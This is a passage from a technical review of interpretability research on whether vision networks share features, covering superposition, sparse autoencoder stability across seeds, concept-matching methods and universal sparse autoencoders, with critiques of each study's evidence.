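Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much superposition can lower a matching score. They write the activations of two networks as

Y_A = Z M_A and Y_B = Z M_B,

where Z holds the value of every feature on every image, and each column of M_A or M_B lists how much of each feature goes into one unit. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and each column has length 1, the correlation between two units is the dot product of their columns. A one-to-one score can then reach 1 only if both networks mix the features in the same combinations.

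A unit that mixes three features equally correlates at only 0.58 with a unit that isolates one of them. For a mix of n features, the correlation is 1/√n, the same as for a single feature spread over n units. In another example, one network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. If each unit weights its two features equally, no two units from different networks correlate above 0.5, although both networks contain the same features.

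Longon and colleagues also prove that disentangling can raise the score to exactly 1. The proof assumes that both networks contain the same features, that few are active at once, that an exact recovery method is available, and that different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations. Their example of shifted pairs fails the last condition. If features 1 and 2 feed the same unit and no other, nobody can tell from that layer which is present. A dictionary can separate features only if each has its own pattern across the units, as in the table above.

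### Toy networks with known features

To test the theory, Longon and colleagues generated about ten million lists of 64 features, where each feature had a 10% chance of being active. They trained small networks to compress each list into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct it, weighting some features more heavily than others in the reconstruction error. For each size, they trained two networks from different seeds.

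Because the features are known, the weights show which units represent them. The two networks arranged their shared features differently, and when Longon's group compared units by these weights, almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5. The researchers then trained an SAE on each network and compared the dictionary entries' activations using soft matching, which extends one-to-one matching to layers of unequal width. For the networks with 16 and 32 units, the score was much higher than when the units themselves were matched. It approached 1 with 32 units, where both networks represent nearly all 64 features. With 8 units the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

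Longon's group gave these SAEs exactly 64 entries, the true number of features. SAEs don't have this advantage in practice, because nobody knows how many features an image classifier has.

### Disentangling vision networks before matching

Longon's group then trained pairs of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 networks on ImageNet from different seeds. They trained an SAE on one intermediate and one deep layer of each network, using the central image position in ResNet50 and the class token in ViT-B/16. They matched the entries on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and used SAEs with random weights as a control for the larger number of entries and their sparsity.

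Matching SAE entries instead of units raised the score in ResNet50's deep layer but lowered it in the intermediate layer. In the transformer, it raised the score in both layers, more so in the deep one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper features are rarer and so more likely to share units, while an intermediate layer may have so little superposition that the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits.

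Differences in feature direction could also explain the transformer results, without any superposition. The activations came from the output of the MLP, which feeds into the residual stream, where the unit axes seem to matter little. If two networks had the same features in rotated directions, their units would match poorly, and an SAE could still help because it isn't tied to the unit axes. The gain in ResNet50's deep layer is better evidence that superposition was hiding matches.

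### Predicting other networks and brains

For regression, only the network that supplies the predictors needs disentangling. In the example with three features, a₁ and a₂ explain a third of the variance of b₂, but f₁ and f₃ explain all of it, since b₂ is a weighted sum of them. Similarly, Longon's group found that in both the toy and the vision networks, one network's SAE entries generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. Predicting SAE entries from SAE entries worked less well than predicting units from units, except in the toy networks with 32 units. The researchers suspect that the two SAEs' errors add up.

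They also predicted brain activity in four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs three times in a scanner. For one person, replacing units with SAE entries improved predictions of activity in the high-level ventral visual areas by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns.

These gains don't prove that the networks and brains share the features in the dictionaries. An SAE applies a nonlinear function before the regression, so it may construct useful predictors that the network itself doesn't use. Longon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They can't rule it out because the true features of a vision network are unknown.

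### Curve detectors without a unit of their own

Matching units between networks could miss a feature that people can recognise. In InceptionV1, Gorton found dictionary directions that detect curves at orientations missing from the known curve units. She identified them using Cammarata and colleagues' artificial curves, and also found that other directions closely matched the known units. If another network had a unit dedicated to one of the missing orientations, a search among InceptionV1's units would find no close match for it.

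The "double curve" unit would cause a similar problem. If it responded equally to two independent kinds of curve, its correlation with another network's detector for only one kind would be at most 0.71. Gorton gives other examples of mixed units, including one that Olah's group could not categorise. The SAE split that unit into directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex line patterns.

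The choice of units to include in the dictionary also matters. InceptionV1 divides some of its layers into branches that process the same input with filters of different sizes, and Gorton first trained a dictionary on a single branch of the layer with the curve detectors. When she later trained one on the whole layer, even the direction most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. A dictionary for one branch can therefore still miss features that the network spreads over several.

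Gorton studied only one network, so nobody has yet matched these extra curve directions with units or directions in another.

### Different seeds give different dictionaries

Two networks' dictionaries may fail to match because the networks have different features, or because the dictionaries started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, demonstrated the second effect in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the autoencoders shared just 30% of their features.

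Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models. They measured the stability of two dictionaries as

stability = max over one-to-one pairings π of (1/k) Σᵢ dᵢ · d′_π(i),

where dᵢ and d′ⱼ are the directions in the two dictionaries, each with length 1, and k is the number of entries. This is the average cosine between matched directions. For TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of entries to be active at once, it was about 0.54 on DINOv2. Fel's group interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive a change of seed. An average of 0.5 could also arise if every direction had a partner at a cosine of 0.5, so the average alone doesn't give the number of concepts that recur.

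### The archetypal remedy

In an ordinary SAE, a dictionary direction can point anywhere, including where the network produces no activations. Fel and colleagues reasoned that keeping directions close to real activations would leave less room for runs to differ. Their archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of activations, with no negative weights. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and use the cluster averages cⱼ. The relaxed version also allows a small correction λᵢ:

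dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ + λᵢ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, the relaxed version was almost as stable as convex NMF, an older dictionary-learning method, and reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

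However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the comparison is seriously flawed. Every archetypal run starts with its directions set to the same cluster averages, so the dictionaries are identical before training. High stability at the end may mean only that the dictionaries didn't move far apart.

Brzozowski and Chung repeated the experiment with the example code that Fel's group published, which uses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. The average cosine between two runs was 0.57 for a TopK SAE with random starting directions and 0.76 for the archetypal SAE. But when they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the shared cluster averages, without the archetypal constraint, it reached 0.93. The shared starting point therefore explains why stability improved, and the constraint reduces stability.

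Brzozowski and Chung also tested whether archetypal SAEs converge from different random starting directions. They did converge in the language model Pythia-160M, but more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from each direction to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for the ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung didn't run this test on a vision model, and their vision experiment covers one category of image, so the constraint might help elsewhere.

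Archetypal SAEs may have other advantages. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single dictionary entries could identify each one. On DINOv2, the relaxed version was right 94% of the time and a TopK SAE 81%. But the stability figures don't show that independent runs find the same concepts. Two different networks also can't share a starting dictionary, because a direction in one network's activations has no fixed meaning in the other's.

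Other studies may have the same problem. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that retraining SAEs on PaliGemma 2, a vision–language model, with another seed gave an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between dictionary entries with the same index. More than 99.5% of entries had their best match at the same index in the other run. Dictionaries with independent random starts would order their entries differently, just as independently trained networks order their units differently. So the runs presumably began from the same dictionary, which makes them weak evidence that the features would recur from an independent start.

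### Other ways to make dictionaries agree

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the instability to the SAE's encoder, which estimates all the amounts fᵢ(x) in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves an optimisation problem for each activation before updating the dictionary. They compared it with six kinds of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models. Across all settings, ConSDL's directions had an average cosine of 0.84 between seeds, versus about 0.71 for the SAEs. The correlation between matched entries' activations was 0.78, versus about 0.57.

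On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 entries had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their counterparts from other seeds, compared with 4,000 for an ordinary ReLU SAE. ConSDL takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, instead ties each entry's encoder weights to its direction and reports better stability for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

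Two entries with similar directions may still be active on different parts of an image. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested whether matched entries have the same effect on a network. He subtracted one entry's contribution from a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP (an image and text model), measured the change in the network's output, and did the same for its match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

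| Layer | Entries per dictionary | Matched pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

None of the 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed, nor did any pair in which the second SAE had random directions. In DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar directions and similar encoder weights (both cosines above 0.7) still failed. Matched entries can therefore have a high stability score without being interchangeable.

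### Separating network differences from dictionary differences

The most direct check is to train several dictionaries on each network from independent random starts, then compare agreement between networks with agreement between dictionaries of the same network. Suppose matched entries from two networks have an average correlation of 0.55. If matched entries from dictionaries trained on the same network correlate at only 0.6, variation between dictionary training runs explains most of the disagreement. If they correlate at 0.9, most of the disagreement must come from the networks.

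Statisticians have a standard correction for unreliable measurements, which one can apply here:

corrected agreement = b / √(w_A w_B),

where b is the correlation between networks and w_A and w_B are the correlations between repeated dictionaries of each network. In the example, the corrected values are 0.92 and 0.61. The formula assumes that the dictionaries' errors are independent. Searching for the best partners also raises all three correlations, so each needs a chance level from shuffled images.

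The comparison must use the same measure within and between networks. Fel's cosine works only within a network, because two networks' directions belong to different spaces. The correlation between entries' activations on the same images works in both cases. Mahner and colleagues similarly compared their universality scores with the agreement between repeated runs on one model.

Longon and colleagues computed their error bars by dividing the images into five parts, not by retraining the SAEs, so the error bars don't show how much the scores depend on the SAE's seed. Seed dependence would normally make two networks' dictionaries look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain the higher scores in the deep layers, but it could explain the lower score in ResNet50's intermediate layer.

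One can also check individual entries. The networks probably differ if an entry recurs in every dictionary of one network but in none of the other's, but an entry's absence from the other network means little if it appears in only one dictionary of its own. Of the 640 entries that Karl Li sampled in each setting, between 50 and 368 passed his test with all four other dictionaries. These would be the best entries to look for in a second network.

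Dictionary size matters too. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of different sizes on text embeddings. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries also appeared in every larger dictionary they tried, up to 131,072 entries. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones. If this also holds for vision, a rare feature in one network's dictionary may have no match in the other's only because the other dictionary is too small.

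Some entries may not recur even though the dictionaries contain the same information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable entries in language model SAEs often lie in a small subspace that recurs across seeds. Each SAE divides this subspace differently. Comparing the spans of groups of entries, as Wang and colleagues did with units, can detect this agreement when single entries don't match.

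## Matching concepts extracted separately from each network

Matrix factorisation and clustering can also break a layer's activations into concepts, usually far fewer than a sparse autoencoder produces. Several groups have used these simpler tools to compare vision networks, first extracting concepts from each network separately and then looking for concepts that correspond. Adding another network later doesn't require retraining anything. However, an apparent difference may come from the extraction rather than the networks, just as two dictionaries of one network can differ when only the seed has changed.

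### Three ways to compare concepts

Suppose one network has a concept for dogs' heads, while a second has separate concepts for ears and snouts.

One way to compare concepts is to correlate how strongly they activate across the same images. As with mixed units, this misses features that the two extractions group differently, so the head concept from one network may correlate only moderately with the ear and snout concepts from the other. When each image has a single value per concept, correlation also ignores position, so a sky concept can match a grass concept because both appear in outdoor photographs.

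One way to compare concepts is to measure the overlap between the image regions where they activate. If ears and snouts each fill half of the head region, each overlaps with it by 50%. This method misses concepts without a location, such as overall lighting, and usually ignores how strongly a concept is active. It can also match concepts that differ in meaning but occupy the same place.

The third option is to predict a concept in one network from all the activations of the other. A regression can add ears and snouts together to get the head concept, so here the prediction is perfect. But this method does not detect a difference in organisation, since the second network may contain enough information to reconstruct the head concept without having that concept itself.

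### Concepts from image patches

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) relies mainly on prediction. Its method, RSVC, handles one category at a time, such as "barbell".

1. For each network, collect images that the network assigns to the category, rightly or wrongly. Cut each into 16 patches and enlarge the patches to full input size.
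2. Run the patches through the network and record a layer's activations in a table A, with one row per patch.
3. Factor the table as A ≈ UW. The ten rows of W are directions in the layer, and U lists how much of each direction every patch contains. The entries of U can't be negative.
4. Pool both networks' patches and recompute U for each network, keeping its W fixed.

A regression with an L1 penalty then predicts each column of one network's U from the other network's A. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual amounts on images not used to fit the regression. Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each network's concepts from its own activations, which gives a practical ceiling. The scores within a network were much higher than the scores between networks.

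Comparisons across many pairs of layers use a score that takes less computation, the highest correlation between a concept and any concept in the other network. This score was usually lower than the regression score, as expected if the two extractions often group features differently. By this measure, similarity was highest in early layers, fell with depth and rose slightly near the output. Even with this score, comparing two ResNets on all 1,000 ImageNet categories took about 20 hours on one graphics card.

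RSVC detected a difference that Kondapaneni and colleagues had deliberately created between two networks. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, after adding a small pink square to some of the pictures. In one training set, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped to identify them. In the other, it appeared on half of all pictures, so it did not help to identify any bird. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, but the second network's activations could not predict it (the correlation was about zero). Two other eider concepts, for the bird's black and white pattern and for water, still had high similarity between the networks.

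### Whether unshared concepts affect decisions

The main comparisons cover four pairs of networks: ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, a small vision transformer with a large one, ResNet-50 with the small transformer, and DINO with MAE, both fine-tuned on NABirds. The networks in the first two pairs differ clearly in accuracy (70.6% against 79.8%, and 81.3% against 85.8%), while those in each of the other two pairs are roughly equal.

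For each concept, Kondapaneni and colleagues estimated its importance to the network's decision with integrated gradients. They increase all the concept amounts from zero to their actual values in 30 steps, measure at each step how sensitive the output is to concept i, and compute

importance of concept i = uᵢ × average sensitivity to uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the concept's actual amount. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. But in every pair except DINO and MAE, several concepts of medium or high importance had low or medium similarity.

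To test whether poor similarity matters, they replaced one concept's column in the first network's concept amounts with the second network's predictions. They then rebuilt the activations and ran the first network's classifier on them. As a control, they replaced the same column with predictions from the first network's own activations. For important concepts, the classifier's output changed more when the second network predicted the concept poorly. Replacing unimportant concepts barely changed the output.

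This shows that the first network's decisions depend on information the regression could not get from the second. It doesn't show that the missing concept explains why the two networks disagree about an image, because the test never changes the second network. A more direct test would start with images the networks classify differently and check whether replacing the concept moves the first network's output towards the second's.

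ResNet-50 has a barbell concept that responds mostly to hands and arms lifting weights. The regression from the small transformer predicted values that were too high for weight plates and too low for people. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights, but a safer conclusion is that a sparse weighted sum of that layer's activations doesn't provide one. The transformer could still have the feature in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear regression can't use.

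They also varied the training of ResNet-18. Changing only the seed left the concepts highly similar. Removing 169 categories of water birds before training the network's main layers reduced accuracy from 34% to 25% but made the concepts only slightly less similar. Adding photographs of cars had a much larger effect, in both directions, and pretraining on ImageNet had the largest. Average similarity was 0.80 between DINO and MAE, and 0.89 between two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds. The two DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights, so their similarity is not a baseline for independent training.

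A later method, *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), isolates differences between two representations without training another model. In its tests, it recovers known differences and finds others that nobody had specified in advance.

### Rosetta concepts in video

In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) match concepts by location. They divide the activations from each video into connected regions of space and time, called tubelets, and group similar tubelets across videos into concepts. They do this separately for every attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

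They also rank the concepts by importance. Removing one concept at a time has little effect on a transformer, so they remove large random sets of concepts thousands of times and, for each concept, average the performance loss over the trials that removed it.

The study compares four models. TCOW tracks objects that pass behind others, one VideoMAE model classifies actions, a second VideoMAE learned without labels, and InternVideo learned to match videos with text. Kowal and colleagues used 30 videos and two actions, rolling something across a flat surface and dropping something behind something. For a group of four concepts, one from each model, the score is

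R = volume covered by all four / volume covered by at least one.

Kowal and colleagues considered only the most important 15% of concepts in each model and required R to exceed 15%. Forty groups of four passed, with an average R of 17.1%, while the average over all possible groups was 0.6%. They take this difference as evidence that the matches are significant, but any groups selected for scores above 15% must average more than 15%. It would be better to compare the forty groups with the number that pass after shuffling the videos given to one model.

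The overlap is also fairly loose. If four regions are equally large and overlap only in a core shared by all four, an R of 17.1% means the core covers about 45% of each region. As with Rosetta neurons, near-duplicates within a model can inflate the count, so there may be far fewer than 40 distinct shared concepts.

The content of the matches is more informative than their number. Early layers share concepts for positions in the video, middle layers share concepts that follow individual objects, and later layers in some models share concepts for events, such as one that follows an object in a hand until it drops. Every model except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic videos, has concepts that follow hands. The position concepts are the least surprising, because any video transformer needs to represent position. The object concepts have some independent support from DAVIS'16, a benchmark for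 outlining a moving object, where concepts from the three models not trained for that task overlapped with the correct outlines by 43% to 46%.

### Concepts as clusters

Both of these methods describe a concept by a direction or by the centre of a group. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, allow a concept to have any shape. They compress the activations to fewer dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then find dense clusters with HDBSCAN. Each point gets a membership score for every cluster and may belong to none.

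They applied this to four vision transformers with the same architecture: a supervised classifier, CLIP, DINO and MAE. The images were a random quarter of ImageNet's training set. To compare two models, they measure how far the membership scores of two points differ in each model:

alignment = 1 − average over pairs (i, j) of |d_A(i, j) − d_B(i, j)|,

where d_A(i, j) is the difference between points i and j in model A. This avoids having to match the clusters first. A similar formula gives the distance between one concept in A and one in B, and the Hungarian algorithm then pairs the concepts.

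DINO and MAE, both trained without labels or captions, were more aligned with each other than with the other two models. In all pairs of models, layers in the first half were more aligned than those in the second. In layer 6 of DINO and MAE, the closest matches included blurriness and zebra stripes. The least similar matches included fine, complex textures, and a fountain paired with something like fog.

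The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. If each point belongs to exactly one cluster, the alignment is the Rand index, the share of pairs of points that are together in both clusterings or apart in both. Two unrelated clusterings with 100 equal clusters score about 0.98, because nearly every pair is apart in both. Soft memberships change this baseline but don't remove the problem. When Vielhaben and colleagues repeated the clustering on the same model, alignment in the late layers was about 0.84 for most models, but this doesn't mean that 84% of the concepts recurred.

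The distance between individual concepts has a related flaw, because it tends to be smaller for rare concepts. With all-or-nothing membership, two unrelated concepts that each cover 1% of the points have a distance of about 0.04, whereas two that each cover 20% and share four-fifths of their points have a distance of 0.15. A large distance may therefore mean that the concepts are common rather than poorly matched.

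### Translation and concept consistency

Despite their different measures, these methods all run the same images through both networks. They differ in what has to agree. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two goals. Let Eₐ turn network A's activations xₐ into concept amounts, and let D_b turn concept amounts into network B's activations. For the same image, the goals are

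translation: D_b(Eₐ(xₐ)) = x_b
concept consistency: Eₐ(xₐ) = E_b(x_b).

Translation and consistency can each hold image by image or only in distribution, where the two sides match only in their overall statistics. RSVC's regression is closer to translation, since it tests whether one network's activations can predict the other's concepts. Matching by correlation or overlap is closer to consistency, after allowing for the concepts being in a different order in each network.

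The two goals are equivalent if reconstruction is perfect and different concept amounts always decode to different activations. Large dictionaries can violate the second condition. Suppose network A represents red with entry 5 and network B with entry 9, but B's dictionary has the same red direction at both entries. A's amounts then decode correctly into B's activations, even though the two networks use different entries for red.

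Dhimoila and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on ImageNet activations from DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer, adding different terms to the training objective. The translation score combines reconstruction with tests of whether classifiers and edits built from one network's dictionary still work with the other's. The consistency score does the same with concept amounts. For both scores, a value near 1 is good.

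| Added to ordinary SAE training | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation, image by image | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency, image by image | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both, image by image | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, in distribution only | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Both in distribution, plus both image by image for 1% of images | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Training for translation mostly fails to produce consistency, and vice versa, so good prediction between networks is weak evidence that they have the same concepts. Matching overall statistics doesn't work without some paired images, but pairing 1% of the images is enough. The last version matched universal sparse autoencoders on translation (0.731) and beat them on consistency (0.435).

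The benchmark compares entries with the same index, and separate training puts them in an arbitrary order, so the zero in the first row doesn't mean that separately trained SAEs have nothing in common. In an experiment with artificial data, two sets of activations came from the same 32 factors. Ordinary SAEs explained 98% of the variance, but only 2.5% of the factors had the same index in both, close to the 3.1% (1 in 32) expected from a random order.

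Dhimoila and colleagues also asked eight people to judge matches in 2,063 trials. Participants saw the top images for an entry in one network and chose which of two other sets of images came from the entry with the same index in another network. They were right 66.5% of the time when the benchmark rated the match as good, 58.6% when it rated the match as bad, and 51.7% for SAEs trained without alignment. The benchmark therefore agrees with human judgment to some extent, but people often had trouble recognising even the matches it rated as good.

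### Choices that change what counts as shared

Vielhaben's group compared extraction methods on the same activations by how often a layer's most similar layer was adjacent to it. For the class token of the supervised transformer, this was true of every layer with the group's own clusters, 83% of layers with k-means, 75% with principal components and 33% with multi-dimensional linear subspaces. The group's clusters did best in most cases, but principal components did best on DINO's image patches. A study that had used linear subspaces could therefore have reported much less shared structure in the same networks.

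Measured similarity also depends on the number of concepts extracted. When Kondapaneni's group increased it from 5 to 20 per category, reconstruction improved, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. A larger set presumably includes finer details that the other network divides differently or lacks. A stronger L1 penalty also lowered similarity, because it left the regression with fewer units. Mahner and colleagues, who used 50 dimensions per model, found that their main results did not depend on that number. Those results concern which dimensions recur more than others, and that ranking can stay the same while the proportion above a given threshold changes.

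Whether a concept counts as shared also depends on which models are in the study. Mahner's group repeated their analysis on random subsets of 32 of their 162 models, and the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.97). Leaving out whole families of models changed it more (0.83).

The images limit which concepts can appear. RSVC uses enlarged patches, which can't show a concept that depends on the whole scene. Kowal and colleagues found that dividing the activations instead of cropping the video gave concepts that better reflected what their models relied on. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that if every patch of a certain colour in ImageNet shows a dog, nobody can tell whether a concept represents the colour or the dog.

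## Training one sparse dictionary on several vision models

Training a single dictionary on several networks at once removes the need to match concepts afterwards. Each entry is meant to stand for the same thing in every network, so researchers can compare networks by checking when each one activates a given entry. But the training objective rewards agreement, so some of the apparent sharing may come from the objective instead of the networks.

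### How a universal sparse autoencoder works

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each model i its own encoder and dictionary Dᵢ, but used the same numbered list of entries for all the models.

1. Pick one model i at random and encode a batch of its activations, keeping only the K largest amounts: z = TopK(Wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)).
2. Use this one code to rebuild every model's activations for the same image patches: x̂ⱼ = zDⱼ.
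3. Add up the errors: L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − zDⱼ‖.
4. Adjust encoder i and dictionary i to reduce L.

Suppose SigLIP is the model being encoded at this step and the patch shows a dog's ear. Its encoder has to use entries that rebuild the activations of both SigLIP and the other models. If DINOv2's dictionary has an ear direction at entry 12, SigLIP's encoder reduces the error by using entry 12 for ears too. Thasarathan and colleagues chose to encode one model per step as a compromise, because encoding every model at every step would take much more memory and computation, while training on one random pair of models at a time converges slowly.

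Step 4 updates only the chosen model's dictionary. Unless the implementation carries gradients over from other steps, each dictionary learns only from its own model's codes, and training pushes only the encoders toward codes that match across models.

The team trained a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet labels. Its dictionary has 6,144 entries, eight times the largest layer width. They used ImageNet's training photographs and kept the validation set for evaluation. SigLIP has no class token, so they dropped the class tokens from the other two models. They also resized DINOv2's grid of patches to match the others and put all three models' activations on a common scale. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

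### Rebuilding one model's activations from another's

Thasarathan and colleagues measured reconstruction by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. When the shared dictionary reconstructed each model's activations from that model's own code, R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. SAEs trained separately on each model reached about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so sharing a dictionary reduced the variance explained for SigLIP and the ViT by about 10 percentage points.

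Reconstruction between models was worse, but R² was positive for every pair, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as evidence of shared features. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) reports an average R² of 0.61 within a model and 0.20 between models for a USAE trained on the same three kinds of model. On average, one model's code therefore explains only about a fifth of the variance in another model's final layer.

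The dictionary also works on unfamiliar pictures. For DINOv2, within-model R² was 0.69 on a set of textures and 0.75 on a set of celebrity faces, but for the ViT it was only 0.46 and 0.45. Some concepts apply more broadly than the ImageNet examples suggest. For example, one that fires on animals' lower jaws also fires on human ones.

### Firing entropy and co-firing

A positive R² between models doesn't show that the models use the same entries for the same things. To check this, Thasarathan and colleagues encoded each validation patch separately with each model's encoder. An entry "fires" if its amount exceeds a threshold. For entry k, let pᵢ be model i's share of all the times the entry fires in any of the M models. The firing entropy is

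FEₖ = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

An entry's normalized firing entropy is 1 if the entry fires equally often in every model and 0 if it fires in only one. With three models, an entry that fires equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The observed distribution has one peak at 1, with over 1,000 entries, and another at about 0.6, which is consistent with entries shared mainly by two models. Few entries score below 0.2.

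High entropy is weak evidence of sharing. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% still score 0.94. An entry could even score 1 by firing on dogs in one model, on cars in another and on clouds in the third, as long as the totals were equal. The second measure, the co-fire proportion, rules this out:

CFPₖ,ᵢ = patches where entry k fires in all models / patches where it fires in model i.

An entry that fired independently on 10% of patches in each of three models would have a co-fire proportion of 1%. To reach 60% by chance, it would have to fire on 77% of patches in each model.

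The paper gives two versions of its main result. The text gives a co-fire proportion of 50% to 80% for roughly the first 100 entries, ranked by importance, while the caption of the same graph gives 60% to 80% for the first 200. Even the text's lower range is far above chance, but 100 entries are less than 2% of the dictionary. The proportion then declines gradually with rank. The averages are 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP.

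Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. These averages can't show that, because a co-fire requires all three models to fire. A lower proportion for DINOv2 means only that its entries more often fire when those of at least one other model don't. Counting co-fires for each pair of models would test the suggestion.

A high co-fire proportion also doesn't show that the networks use a concept. Any property that an encoder can read from all three networks' activations can become a shared entry, and the most important shared entries include yellow and blue, which are already present in the pixels. Thasarathan and colleagues don't report a control that adds an untrained network to the set, which would show how many shared entries the method finds when training can't be the reason.

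### Whether important concepts are more widely shared

The paper concludes that the most important concepts are also highly universal. It measures an entry's importance by its energy,

energy(k) = ‖(average of zₖ) × dₖ‖²,

where dₖ is the entry's direction in the model's dictionary and the average includes patches where the entry is silent. Across all entries, energy correlates with the number of co-fires at r = 0.63. Among entries with more than 1,000 co-fires, r rises to 0.89.

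An entry's number of co-fires and its energy both increase with how often it fires, so part of this correlation would appear even if important entries were no more widely shared than others. Suppose two entries are equally strong when they fire and equally universal, with co-fires making up 30% of each one's firings. If one fires on 1,000 patches and the other on 10,000, the second has 3,000 co-fires instead of 300. Its average amount is also ten times as large, so its energy is a hundred times as large.

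The size of the effect depends on how much firing frequency varies. If the logarithms of an entry's firing frequency, co-fire proportion and strength vary independently, and the first has twice the standard deviation of each of the others, then the logarithms of energy and co-fire count correlate at 0.8. This is between the two published figures, even though the example assumes that importance and universality are unrelated.

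The ranking by co-fire proportion is better evidence because it divides by firing frequency. The most energetic entries have the highest proportions, which gives the claim some support that the correlations don't. Comparing entries that fire about equally often would show how strong the relationship is. Energy measures an entry's contribution to the reconstruction, which may differ from its effect on the network's output.

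### Overlap with separately trained dictionaries

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model, then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair its directions one to one with the model's directions in the USAE. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5.

| Model | Matches, all entries | Average cosine, 1,000 entries with most co-fires |
|---|---|---|
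| SigLIP | 23% | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.52 |

Random vectors with the same mean and variance as the separate dictionaries produced no matches. Between 62% and 77% of the shared dictionary's directions have no close counterpart in the separate one. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training uncovers shared concepts that separate training may miss. This could happen if a concept improves the reconstruction of one model's activations too little to be included in that model's dictionary, but improves reconstruction enough across three models to be included in the shared one.

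The other explanation is that the joint objective changes the entries. If one model has separate features for ears and snouts, and another has one for whole heads, the shared code with the lowest loss might use a compromise that suits both models but is not a natural feature of either. Such an entry would be shared across models in the joint dictionary but have no match in any separate SAE, as would a newly discovered concept.

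A random-vector baseline is too easy to beat and can't distinguish these explanations. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds also learn some different directions, so many of the unmatched directions could be due to the seed alone. Dictionary entries that recur in several USAE runs and are missing from several separate SAEs of each model would support the claim of new concepts.

The last column shows better matches for the dictionary entries that co-fire most, especially in DINOv2, so the core of the shared dictionary is at least partly independent of joint training.

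### Differences within and between concepts

Because the entries have common numbers, one can use feature visualisation on the same entry in several models. In coordinated activation maximisation, Thasarathan and colleagues start with one image per model and adjust each until it activates entry k as strongly as possible in its model:

xᵢ* = the image x that maximises zₖ,ᵢ(x) − λR(x),

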